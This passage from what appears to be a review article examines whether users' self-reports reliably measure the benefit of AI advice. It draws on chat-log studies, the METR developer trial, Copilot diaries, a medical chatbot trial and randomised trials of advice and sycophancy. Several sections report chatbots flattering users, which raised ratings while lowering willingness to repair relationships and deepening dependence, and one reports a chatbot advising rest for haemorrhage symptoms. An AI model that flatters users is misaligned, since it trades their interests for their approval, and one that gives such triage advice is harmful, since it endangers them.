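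Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave at the time, and 66% of participants mentioned it when they looked back at the end. Lai and colleagues see this as exaggeration in hindsight, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of choices and the second is a share of people. Someone who cited urgency for three of her 15 choices, which was the average, could reasonably mention it in a summary. The bigger worry for experience sampling is that urgency was already the most common reason at the time, so asking people immediately did not stop them from giving a reason that failed to predict their choices.

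Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had described this kind of error in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what causes their behaviour, so they offer a plausible theory instead. The theory may be right, as it was for effort in the email study, without coming from any special insight.

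Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can know what they feel, what they are paying attention to and what they intend. On this account, the woman with bad sleep can tell a researcher that she was anxious when she opened the chatbot, but she may be wrong that anxiety is why she opened it. The emails in Lai and colleagues' study were imaginary, and nobody had to use the drafts, so the error may be larger or smaller when people seek real advice.

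### What a chat history adds and leaves out

Chat logs can give researchers information that users probably couldn't report themselves. Karnam and colleagues' dataset, InVivoGPT, contains about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled ChatGPT an advisor in 47.6% of exchanges (each a user's message and the reply), an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%. The most common topics in the advisor exchanges were health (20.8%) and finance (15.7%).

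The chat logs also show that ChatGPT changed. Over the period, the share of its replies with human-like features, such as expressions of empathy, rose from about 30% to about 60%, while the share of users' messages with such features stayed between 20% and 30%. The share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions for how to continue rose from about 11% to almost 50%. A user who says her chats have become longer and more personal may be right but not realise that the chatbot has changed too.

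Researchers still have to interpret logs. Karnam and colleagues' 47.6% covers guidance on any subject, including politics and history, while Anthropic's stricter definition of personal guidance covered only 6% of conversations with Claude. The two studies also differ in their users and in whether they count exchanges or conversations, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. GPT-4o's labels for ChatGPT's role matched human judgment only 72% of the time in a check of 50 conversations.

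The largest gap in the logs is what happens after the chat. Karnam and colleagues report whether users follow suggestions, but only inside the conversation. If ChatGPT offers to turn a diet into a weekly menu and the user types "yes", their figures count her as following the suggestion, even if she never cooks any of it.

Suppose the woman with bad sleep donated her chat history. A researcher would see when she asked, what she said and which three changes the chatbot recommended. He wouldn't see that she kept drinking coffee, that her deadline passed, or that her sister had told her to leave her phone outside the bedroom. If she never mentioned sleep to the chatbot again, he couldn't tell whether she had recovered, given up on the plan or gone to a doctor.

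She might also have asked another chatbot. Of the 408 people whose histories Sehgal and colleagues examined, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month, and those chats were not in the data. A diary can cover every service a person uses. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), participants made an entry each time they used any AI model over four days, noting which one they chose and why.

Intentions are also hard to read from messages, so researchers have to ask users about them. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the full chat histories of 36 students but could not establish what the students had wanted or felt beyond what they typed. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied users' thoughts alongside their messages, and found that the two differed and that language models had difficulty inferring the thoughts.

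### Checking diaries and momentary reports

The errors that Parry and Cheng and their colleagues found are mostly in retrospective reports. Someone who can't rank six months of requests may still be able to say in the evening what she asked a chatbot at breakfast. Tests of same-day reports are much rarer, but their results are somewhat encouraging for reports of behaviour. In *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity to digital trace measures* (2022), Verbeij, Pouwels and colleagues found that teenagers' momentary reports predicted other measures about as well as phone records did.

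The delay was only minutes in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). At the end of a survey, Xu and Malkin asked people whether they had used AI to complete it, and assured them that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 38.8% said yes, and the researchers had already flagged suspicious copying and pasting for 89.5% of these. On Prolific, nobody said yes. Recent use that people admit to is therefore usually real, but the study gives little indication of how many people use AI and deny it.

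In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether ratings of AI advice last. They built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation when it ends, and again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and supplied 71 follow-up ratings for 182 conversations. When they changed their rating of trust, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of six qualities they rated, so it could be due to chance.

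This is close to the scheduled second prompt described earlier, except that an event sets the time. It suits advice that leads to a purchase or a booking, which produces a record such as a confirmation email, but not advice on something like sleep, where an improvement doesn't. Because it compares one opinion with a later one, it can show that people changed their minds but not that they were right to.

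In a diary study by Volpato and colleagues, participants could attach the transcript of each conversation to their entry about it. A researcher could use the transcripts they supplied to check whether people describe their conversations accurately, but not to find conversations they left out. To find those, the researcher would also need participants to donate their full chat histories at the end of the study, and could then compare the entries with every request for advice made on the same days.

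## Self-reports compared with measured performance

A chat history records what a chatbot recommended but not whether the recommendation helped. To check a user's opinion of whether it helped, researchers need a separate measurement, such as timing the task or scoring answers against a key. Such measurements are rare for personal advice, so most of the evidence comes from programming, short everyday tasks and quiz questions. In these studies, people reported single events quite accurately but often misjudged how much AI had helped them, especially when they never found out how each attempt would have gone without AI.

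### The estimate and the clock

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known comparison, run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. In total, the developers completed 246 tasks, with and without AI, which took about two hours each.

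Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the low end of that interval, their estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

The 19% comes from a regression that allows for the difficulty of each task:

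log *T* = *α* + *β*·*AI* + *δ*·log *F* + *ε*

Here *T* is the time the task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's forecast for the task without AI, and *ε* is everything else that affected the time. The constants *α* and *δ* describe how forecasts relate to actual times. The effect of AI is e^*β* − 1, so a *β* of 0.174 means 19% more time. Adjusting for the forecast matters because the coin tosses put slightly harder tasks in the AI condition, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. Comparing average times without this adjustment would have given a slowdown of 34%.

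The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who knew their code extremely well. Coding assistants have improved a great deal since then, and METR repeated the trial with newer ones in late 2025. The lasting lesson is the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times, which doesn't depend on why AI slowed them down. For instance, some developers said that taking part had led them to overuse AI, which may have exaggerated the slowdown, but they still didn't notice it.

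Outside experts made even less accurate predictions. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists, who predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted 38%.

The measured times came mostly from the developers' own logs of how long they spent on each task. Becker and colleagues checked these logs against screen recordings where they had them. On those tasks, the logs gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings 25%. The developers reported their task times accurately even though they misjudged what difference AI had made. A diary that records how long each task took can therefore produce good data even if the diarist doesn't know whether AI helps.

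Participants also had a fair sense of which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, at least a third of the task time. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

### Why experience didn't correct the estimate

The developers hadn't noticed the slowdown when they gave their final estimate, although by then they had worked both with and without AI. Each had completed only about 15 tasks, say eight with AI and seven without, and the tasks varied a lot in length. The forecast times had a standard deviation of 80 minutes for the tasks with AI and 63 for those without. If one developer's tasks varied that much, the difference between her two averages would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 37 minutes. A 19% slowdown adds only about 20 minutes to a typical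 task, so even with a perfect memory she couldn't have detected it by comparing the two sets.

The developers' average estimate stayed close to their forecast, so they probably relied on what they already believed. Chance alone would have made some of them too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

The developers may also have confused ease with speed. People who say that AI saves them time may be sincerely reporting that the work felt more pleasant. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the results and showing no activity on screen. One developer said the work felt like less effort, although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

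*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on much simpler tasks that show more exactly where such estimates go wrong. Its three studies had 2,691 participants in all and used 24 tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, naming five Olympic medallists or writing a short thank-you message. In the second study, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page.

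| Average seconds per task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted accurately how long the tasks would take without AI, presumably because tasks such as arithmetic and writing thank-you notes were familiar. They expected the tasks to take half as long with AI as they actually did. Just writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than they had predicted for the whole task. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and on the easier tasks AI made people 10 seconds slower.

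This partly reflects the study's rules, which required people in the AI group to send at least one prompt even to add two numbers. But participants in the first study used AI on 38% of the easier tasks even when they were free not to, more than the 20% a separate sample had predicted.

The predictions and the timings came from different samples. Although 307 people took part in both, Yu and colleagues did not compare anyone's prediction with their own time. The result therefore shows that people overestimate the time savings on average, but not how wrong any one person is. People might also correct their predictions after some practice.

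The third study suggests that a little practice doesn't help people judge whether AI saves time. Yu and colleagues had some of their 592 participants do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two more. People who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started with AI also agreed less that working alone was faster, although participants who chose AI took about seven seconds longer than those who didn't.

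Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI makes people worse at judging its speed. The shift was only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and participants answered the question at the end, so those who had just used AI may have been justifying their choice. But they showed no sign of learning how long AI takes, and they had little to learn from because the timer was hidden.

Yu and colleagues also asked about mental effort. People predicted that AI would reduce it by 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, and the people who did the tasks reported a difference of 0.62. Here the error was in the predictions about working alone, which people expected to be harder than it was. Researchers can't check these reports against a clock, since only the person doing the task can feel the effort.

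### Higher opinions without a measured change in output

People can come to like an AI tool much more without any visible change in what they produce. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) tested this at Microsoft in the summer of 2023 by combining a diary study with a randomised trial. Among engineers who had not regularly used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, they randomly chose some to receive it for three weeks, while the others agreed to do without such tools. A third group already used Copilot and kept using it. Everyone received a short diary form each day and answered the same survey before and after. The company's systems also recorded their work automatically (telemetry).

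The researchers compared telemetry from the three weeks with telemetry from the six weeks before. For each measure, they subtracted the change in the group without Copilot from the change among the new users, so that a busy month for everyone wouldn't count as an effect of Copilot.

| What changed | Result | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, new users: "I like using AI coding tools" | Rose from 2.72 to 3.61 | below 0.0001 |
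| Survey, new users: "AI coding tools are useful" | Rose from 2.93 to 3.51 | 0.001 |
| Survey, new users: trust in the tools | No significant change | |
| Telemetry: pull requests (proposed code changes) | 0.1 more than without Copilot | 0.9 |
| Telemetry: minutes spent in development software | 21.1 fewer | 0.6 |
| Telemetry: amount of code changed | 89.9 lower | 0.5 |

The engineers' opinions rose, but the telemetry couldn't show whether their work had changed, so these results don't show that they imagined the benefit. The analysis of opinions included only 35 new users and 29 people without Copilot, and Butler and colleagues put the chance of detecting an effect on the amount of code changed at 6%. Three weeks may also have been too short to learn the tool.

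The 1,235 diaries help explain why. Engineers often wrote that they had spent the day in meetings, on email or planning, and had no code to write. Some used Copilot in ways that would barely affect counts of code, such as looking up commands they would otherwise have searched for on the web. The diaries also contain strong claims. For example, one diarist wrote that Copilot's suggestions had raised productivity by 50%, which neither the diarist nor the researchers could verify.

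About a quarter of the group without Copilot broke the rules by trying AI tools, and about a quarter of the group with Copilot did so by never using it. Butler and colleagues understandably left these people out when comparing opinions, but people who persist with a new tool probably like it more than those who give up. An intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone by the group they were randomly assigned to, would have avoided this bias.

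In their results section, Butler and colleagues also report that 84% of coded remarks were positive. Their summary presents this as the share of participants who reported positive changes in their work, which overstates the finding because one person could supply several remarks.

After three weeks with Copilot, engineers agreed more strongly that they had a unique set of technical skills, with their rating rising from 4.22 to 4.46. The rating also rose in the group without Copilot, from 4.23 to 4.46. Without this comparison group, a researcher might have concluded that AI makes engineers more confident.

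A larger survey can't replace a measurement of performance. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made work three times as fast. For questions about the value of the work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher, because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard for her data much faster than usual, even though the dashboard hardly matters to her project. People can also confuse speed with value when they judge AI advice. If a chatbot takes one minute to write a savings plan that would have taken someone an evening, she gets the plan much faster, but she doesn't benefit if she never follows it.

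METR asked respondents about value in three ways so that it could compare the answers. It first asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It then asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Third, it asked what fraction of last month's value they would have delivered without AI, which should be roughly 1 divided by the number of months. The answers were moderately correlated, although those to the first and third questions differed more than METR had expected. METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for inconsistent or impossible answers, such as working hours that added up to far more than 100%.

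Such checks can catch careless answers and misunderstood questions, but not sincere mistakes. If the developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues had wrongly believed that AI cut their time by 20%, they could have answered 1.25 months, 1.25 copies and 0.8 of the value, and passed every check.

The respondents also estimated, from memory a year later, that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, when AI was slowing them down. The two groups were different people, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results may be right, but an estimate recalled after a year isn't reliable enough to confirm that.

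METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the errors found in the earlier trial. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims about AI that METR doubted, one seemed to be producing more work rather than more valuable work, and the remaining two had given too little information to judge. These findings are a reason to distrust the most extreme answers, but they are weak evidence about the median respondent.

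METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was equivalent to 29% of their salary. People answer such questions less carefully when nothing is at stake. METR suggests actually taking away access for a month with some probability. Respondents would then take the question more seriously, and those who lost access would learn what working without AI is like.

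### Judging whether an advisor is right

For most advice, accuracy matters more than saving time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that users' ratings can track accuracy. It also shows that a low rating may do little to protect users from wrong advice.

In each of the four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, and answered again. Over the first four conversations, the advisor was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

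In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in the second did not. At the end, both groups rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the advisor in real life and how often it had been wrong.

| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow it in real life, with feedback | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
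| Would follow it in real life, without feedback | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| How often it was wrong, with feedback | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often it was wrong, without feedback | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Took its side on the last question, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Took its side on the last question, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

Participants who received feedback clearly rated the advisor that was always right above the one that was always wrong. Their estimates of how often each advisor was wrong did better, separating all three advisors. But they said they were almost as likely to follow an advisor that was right half the time as one that was always right. A researcher would therefore learn more by asking people how often a chatbot has been wrong than by asking whether they would rely on it.

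Students whose advisor had been wrong four times out of four still followed it on 61% of the last questions. They rated it 2.5 out of 7 only after seeing the last answer, so not all of them had already judged it to be bad when they followed it. The last question was also the one they had been least sure about, and Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The result is still striking, because there were only two possible answers and anyone who had spotted the pattern could have chosen the opposite. People's ratings of an advisor evidently don't always match how much they follow its advice, and a study that measures only one of the two may miss the harm.

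Without feedback, the advisor's record made no clear difference to whether people followed its advice. Because the first two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third with 420 students and assigned the feedback at random. The last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with the AI and received feedback, 67% switched to the wrong answer if the advisor had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

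Ordinary chatbots aren't designed to argue for wrong answers, so these experiments show how people judge an unreliable advisor, not how unreliable chatbots are. Participants also saw the correct answer soon afterwards, which doesn't happen when someone asks a chatbot about a career or a quarrel.

For medical advice, doctors can supply the correct answers needed to measure performance. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), researchers led from Oxford gave 1,298 adults in Britain written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what kind of care the patient needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right kind of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three chatbots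 or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the AI models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time. The group without a chatbot chose the right care about as often as the chatbot users, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, that ratio would put the other group at about 47%.

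Some of the models' knowledge did not reach people's final answers because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. More was lost when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

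One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Two others sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person might have been quite satisfied with this advice, so a rating collected at the end of the chat would have been a poor measure of its quality.

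The participants worked from written cases and had no symptoms of their own to notice or worry about. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) dated from 2024. A University of Oxford summary quotes one of the researchers saying that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician", but the trial can't show this for newer models. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance. Their method will still be useful after these models are replaced, because it scores what the person decided after the chat instead of the chatbot's medical knowledge.

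### When users can judge

A user's opinion of AI help deserves more weight if she soon sees the result and knows from experience what would have happened otherwise. Someone asking about a frozen phone meets both conditions, while someone asking about a mole meets neither, because she can feel relieved right away without learning whether the mole is harmless.

How well people judge AI advice also depends on what they already know. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that people who were 90% sure of their first answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. For people who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. People mostly ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when they tend to be worst at telling good advice from bad.

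Trying both alternatives helps only if the cases are similar or numerous. A baker who makes a loaf from a chatbot's recipe and her usual one on the same afternoon can taste which is better. The woman with bad sleep has also tried her old routine and the chatbot's plan, but her weeks, like the developers' tasks, vary too much for her to notice the difference.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking users for each part of the comparison and calculating the difference themselves. They would ask the sleeper how long she slept on nights with the plan and on nights without it, rather than how much sleep the plan has gained her. They would ask how many of the chatbot's statements she has since found to be wrong before asking whether she trusts it. They could also ask which of her problems it seems to help with most, since the developers were fairly good at judging which of their tasks AI helped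 with most.

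## Randomised trials in which users report the results

However carefully a user compares her own good and bad weeks, she can't see how she would have done without the advice. Researchers can estimate this for a group by letting chance decide who gets the advice and who gets something else, then asking everyone the same questions. The answers are still self-reports and still contain errors, but the comparison changes what they mean:

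difference between the groups' reports = effect of the advice + difference between the groups' average errors

Errors that are equally large in both groups cancel out when the groups are compared. Inflated first scores and the wish to please a researcher should mostly cancel out, and natural recovery, including regression to the mean, does too. Errors caused by the advice itself, such as higher ratings for a flattering advisor, stay in the result.

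### A trial with a hobby group

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran in July 2025. The 2,302 participants were broadly representative of British adults. Each chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that topic. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, all of which included a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

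In eight of the conditions, people discussed a problem from their chosen subject. These covered every combination of three settings: whether the instructions to the model stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether the model received the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked about their hobbies or interests. Everyone completed questionnaires on mood and well-being before the conversation, immediately afterwards, and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the last round, which paid a higher hourly rate.

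| At the follow-up | Personal advice | Hobby conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the chatbot's advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Answer to "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", followers minus non-followers, on a five-point scale | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Change in well-being since the start, followers minus non-followers, on a combined score | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Three-quarters of the people who chatted about a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, and they felt better than those who hadn't. Most people who chatted about a hobby (last column) also said they had followed advice, and they felt better than the non-followers in their group by the same amount. A diary study of only people with problems would have lacked this comparison, so its results could have been mistaken for strong evidence that the chatbot's advice helped.

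### What the 16 points mean

Discussing a problem instead of a hobby raised the share of people who later reported following advice from 59.5% to 75.6%, a difference of 16.1 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Missing answers can't explain this difference, because it would still be about 10 points even if everyone who dropped out of the advice conditions had ignored the advice and everyone who dropped out of the hobby condition had followed it.

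The 59.5% includes some people who really did follow advice, so it isn't the rate of false claims, and the 16 points don't account for all the real following. The hobby chatbot made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, although nobody had instructed it to, and someone who talked about board games could easily have tried a game it recommended. The trial doesn't show how much of the 59.5% is real, because nobody checked what people did.

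False claims could even have made the difference look smaller than it was. If one in five of the people who hadn't followed any advice said they had, in both groups, the true rates would be 69.5% and 49.4%, which are 20 points apart. But false claims may have been more common in the advice group, because people might find it more embarrassing to admit that they did nothing about their health than that they never tried a board game. If half of each group really followed the advice, the reported figures would arise if 51% of the non-followers in the advice group and 19% of those in the hobby group falsely said they had followed it. That is a large gap, so embarrassment probably doesn't account for all 16 points.

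Part of the one-point difference in feeling better between people who followed the advice and people who didn't may also come from the question's wording. The question is about "the advice you followed", so a person who followed none can hardly answer that it helped a lot. Researchers can detect this effect by giving a control group the same question.

### Well-being compared with the hobby group

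The researchers combined ten questionnaires, covering subjects such as depression, anxiety, sleep and job satisfaction, into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the difference had nearly disappeared (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04).

Luettgau and colleagues fairly conclude that the advice brought no lasting benefit over casual conversation. The paper's full title goes further, saying that following AI advice "does not improve their well-being". The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't show whether either kind of chat was better than none. Hobby advice may also be good for people. If a chatbot persuades someone to take up painting again, she may feel better for weeks, and advice about a difficult manager would have to help her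 at least as much to show a benefit in this trial.

A comparison group can also protect an advisor from unfair blame. On two short scales for depression and anxiety, about 6% to 8% of participants got clearly worse between the first session and the follow-up, and the rate was similar in every condition, including the hobby one. Without that comparison, the figures would have looked like a warning about AI advice. The hobby group had only about 250 people, though, so the trial could easily have missed a rare harm.

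Giving the model personal information slightly raised both reported advice-following, from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the well-being score at the follow-up, by 0.05. But people who got personalised advice still ended up no better off than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think personalisation offset the harm of dwelling on a problem instead of adding a benefit.

They also acknowledge other limits. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and they may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers expected. The trial tested one model and one short conversation in one country, and didn't recruit people in crisis. A second program also checked every reply and replaced those it judged harmful. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply, so the advisor tested was somewhat safer than the public version.

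### Comparing people by the group they were assigned to

In both groups, well-being improved more among people who followed the advice than among those who didn't. This doesn't show that following the advice helped, because the trial randomised only what people talked about, not whether they acted on the advice. Those who followed it may have been more motivated or less busy, and might have improved anyway.

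An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem because it compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they complied. Suppose 200 people sleep badly, and researchers randomly assign half of them to a chatbot's sleep plan. Half the people in each group are well organised. They will gain 40 minutes of sleep over the next few weeks whatever happens, and they follow any plan they get. The other half are overworked, will gain 10 minutes, and won't follow a plan.

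| Average gain in minutes of sleep | If the plan is useless | If the plan adds 20 minutes for those who follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Followers in the plan group | 40 | 60 |
| Non-followers in the plan group | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone in the plan group | 25 | 35 |
| Everyone in the comparison group | 25 | 25 |
| Followers minus non-followers | 30 | 50 |
| Plan group minus comparison group | 0 | 10 |

Comparing followers with non-followers makes a useless plan appear to add half an hour a night. Comparing followers with the whole comparison group is less misleading but still wrong, since the plan then appears to add 15 minutes. The intention-to-treat result is correct in both columns, but it measures the average gain from being given the plan when half the people ignore it.

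To estimate the gain for those who follow the plan, researchers can divide the intention-to-treat result by the difference between the groups in the share who follow it. Here that is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 minutes. This estimate is valid only if being assigned to the plan affects sleep solely through following it. The British trial does not meet this condition, because talking about a problem changed people's mood before they could act on any advice.

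By the same reasoning, the trial can show little about the effect of following advice. In the advice group, 16 more people per 100 followed advice than in the hobby group. If following it raises well-being by 0.11, the advice group's average would be only about 0.02 higher (0.16 × 0.11). The interval for the measured difference, −0.07 to 0.04, is much too wide to rule this out. The trial is therefore good evidence that a single conversation about a problem does little more for average well-being than one about a hobby, but weak evidence that following the advice has no benefit.

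### Flattery and the ratings it earns

Luettgau and colleagues found no link between how sycophantic the chatbot was overall and whether people followed its advice. When they looked at kinds of sycophancy separately, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. This result was exploratory. People who invite flattery may also differ from those who don't, so experiments that randomise flattery provide clearer evidence of its effect.

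*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two such trials, with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* (2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In two of the three experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past in eight rounds of live chat with an AI model that either approved or disapproved of their actions.

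| Effect of approval, compared with disapproval | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

People whose conduct the AI approved of also trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. In their messages to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those whose conduct the AI had criticised. Anyone who chose between the two versions by users' ratings would pick the one that left people less willing to make up. Many participants described the flattering model as objective or fair, so asking them whether the advice was biased wouldn't have revealed the problem.

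Telling people that a human, not an AI, wrote the reply raised their opinion of the reply but didn't change how much its approval swayed them. A "written by AI" warning is therefore unlikely to protect users.

The experiments measured people's intentions straight after the chat, not whether they apologised the following week. In the imagined conflicts, outsiders had judged the person to be wrong, but in the real ones nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. A researcher could get closer to an outcome by asking both people in the quarrel a few weeks later whether they were on speaking terms.

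Because every reply either approved or disapproved, the design also can't show whether flattery raises ratings or criticism lowers them. Later studies suggest that both happen. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants trusted an AI instructed to be objective less than an ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26 on a five-point scale) and were less satisfied with it. Their ratings of the ordinary AI didn't differ significantly from those of deliberately flattering versions, perhaps because it already flattered a lot. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or mildly affirming replies than for critical ones, but fell when the flattery became heavy. Flattery may therefore raise ratings only when it is mild enough that users don't notice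 it.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found, however, that a conversation with an unmodified chatbot moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings. Among those who use AI for personal advice, this happened whichever way they leaned. A chatbot can flatter a person's character and still talk her out of a plan, so a study should measure flattery and the effect on decisions separately.

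### Three weeks with a flattering advisor

It takes more than one chat to show whether people tire of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, a neutral or a challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that approval might do harm.

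After each session, users of the flattering version still felt better and more understood than users of the neutral version, found the conversation more helpful and more firmly intended to act on the advice. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. They also came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for personal advice. If one of these users had kept a diary, she would have recorded a series of helpful conversations. She probably wouldn't have noticed such a small difference in her satisfaction with her social life, and she couldn't have known what caused it.

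These effects are small, and the social-satisfaction measure was exploratory. The group that had no AI completed only the first and last surveys, while the three chatbot groups also answered questions after every session. Answering those questions may have affected them, so comparisons with the no-AI group need extra care. The comparison between flattering and neutral versions doesn't have this problem.

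In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the flattering version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Researchers who want users' opinions of the advice should therefore ask about it specifically rather than ask about the chatbot.

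A change within one group can also mislead researchers. Cheng and colleagues studied oracle requests, in which users ask an AI to settle a personal question, using chats from a three-week experiment with flattering, balanced and challenging chatbots. These requests rose somewhat in every group, but the rise was statistically significant only among users of the flattering chatbot (p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.19 for the balanced one). When the researchers compared the trends directly, they found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.99), so the significant rise in one group doesn't show that flattery had an effect.

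### Five days of relationship advice

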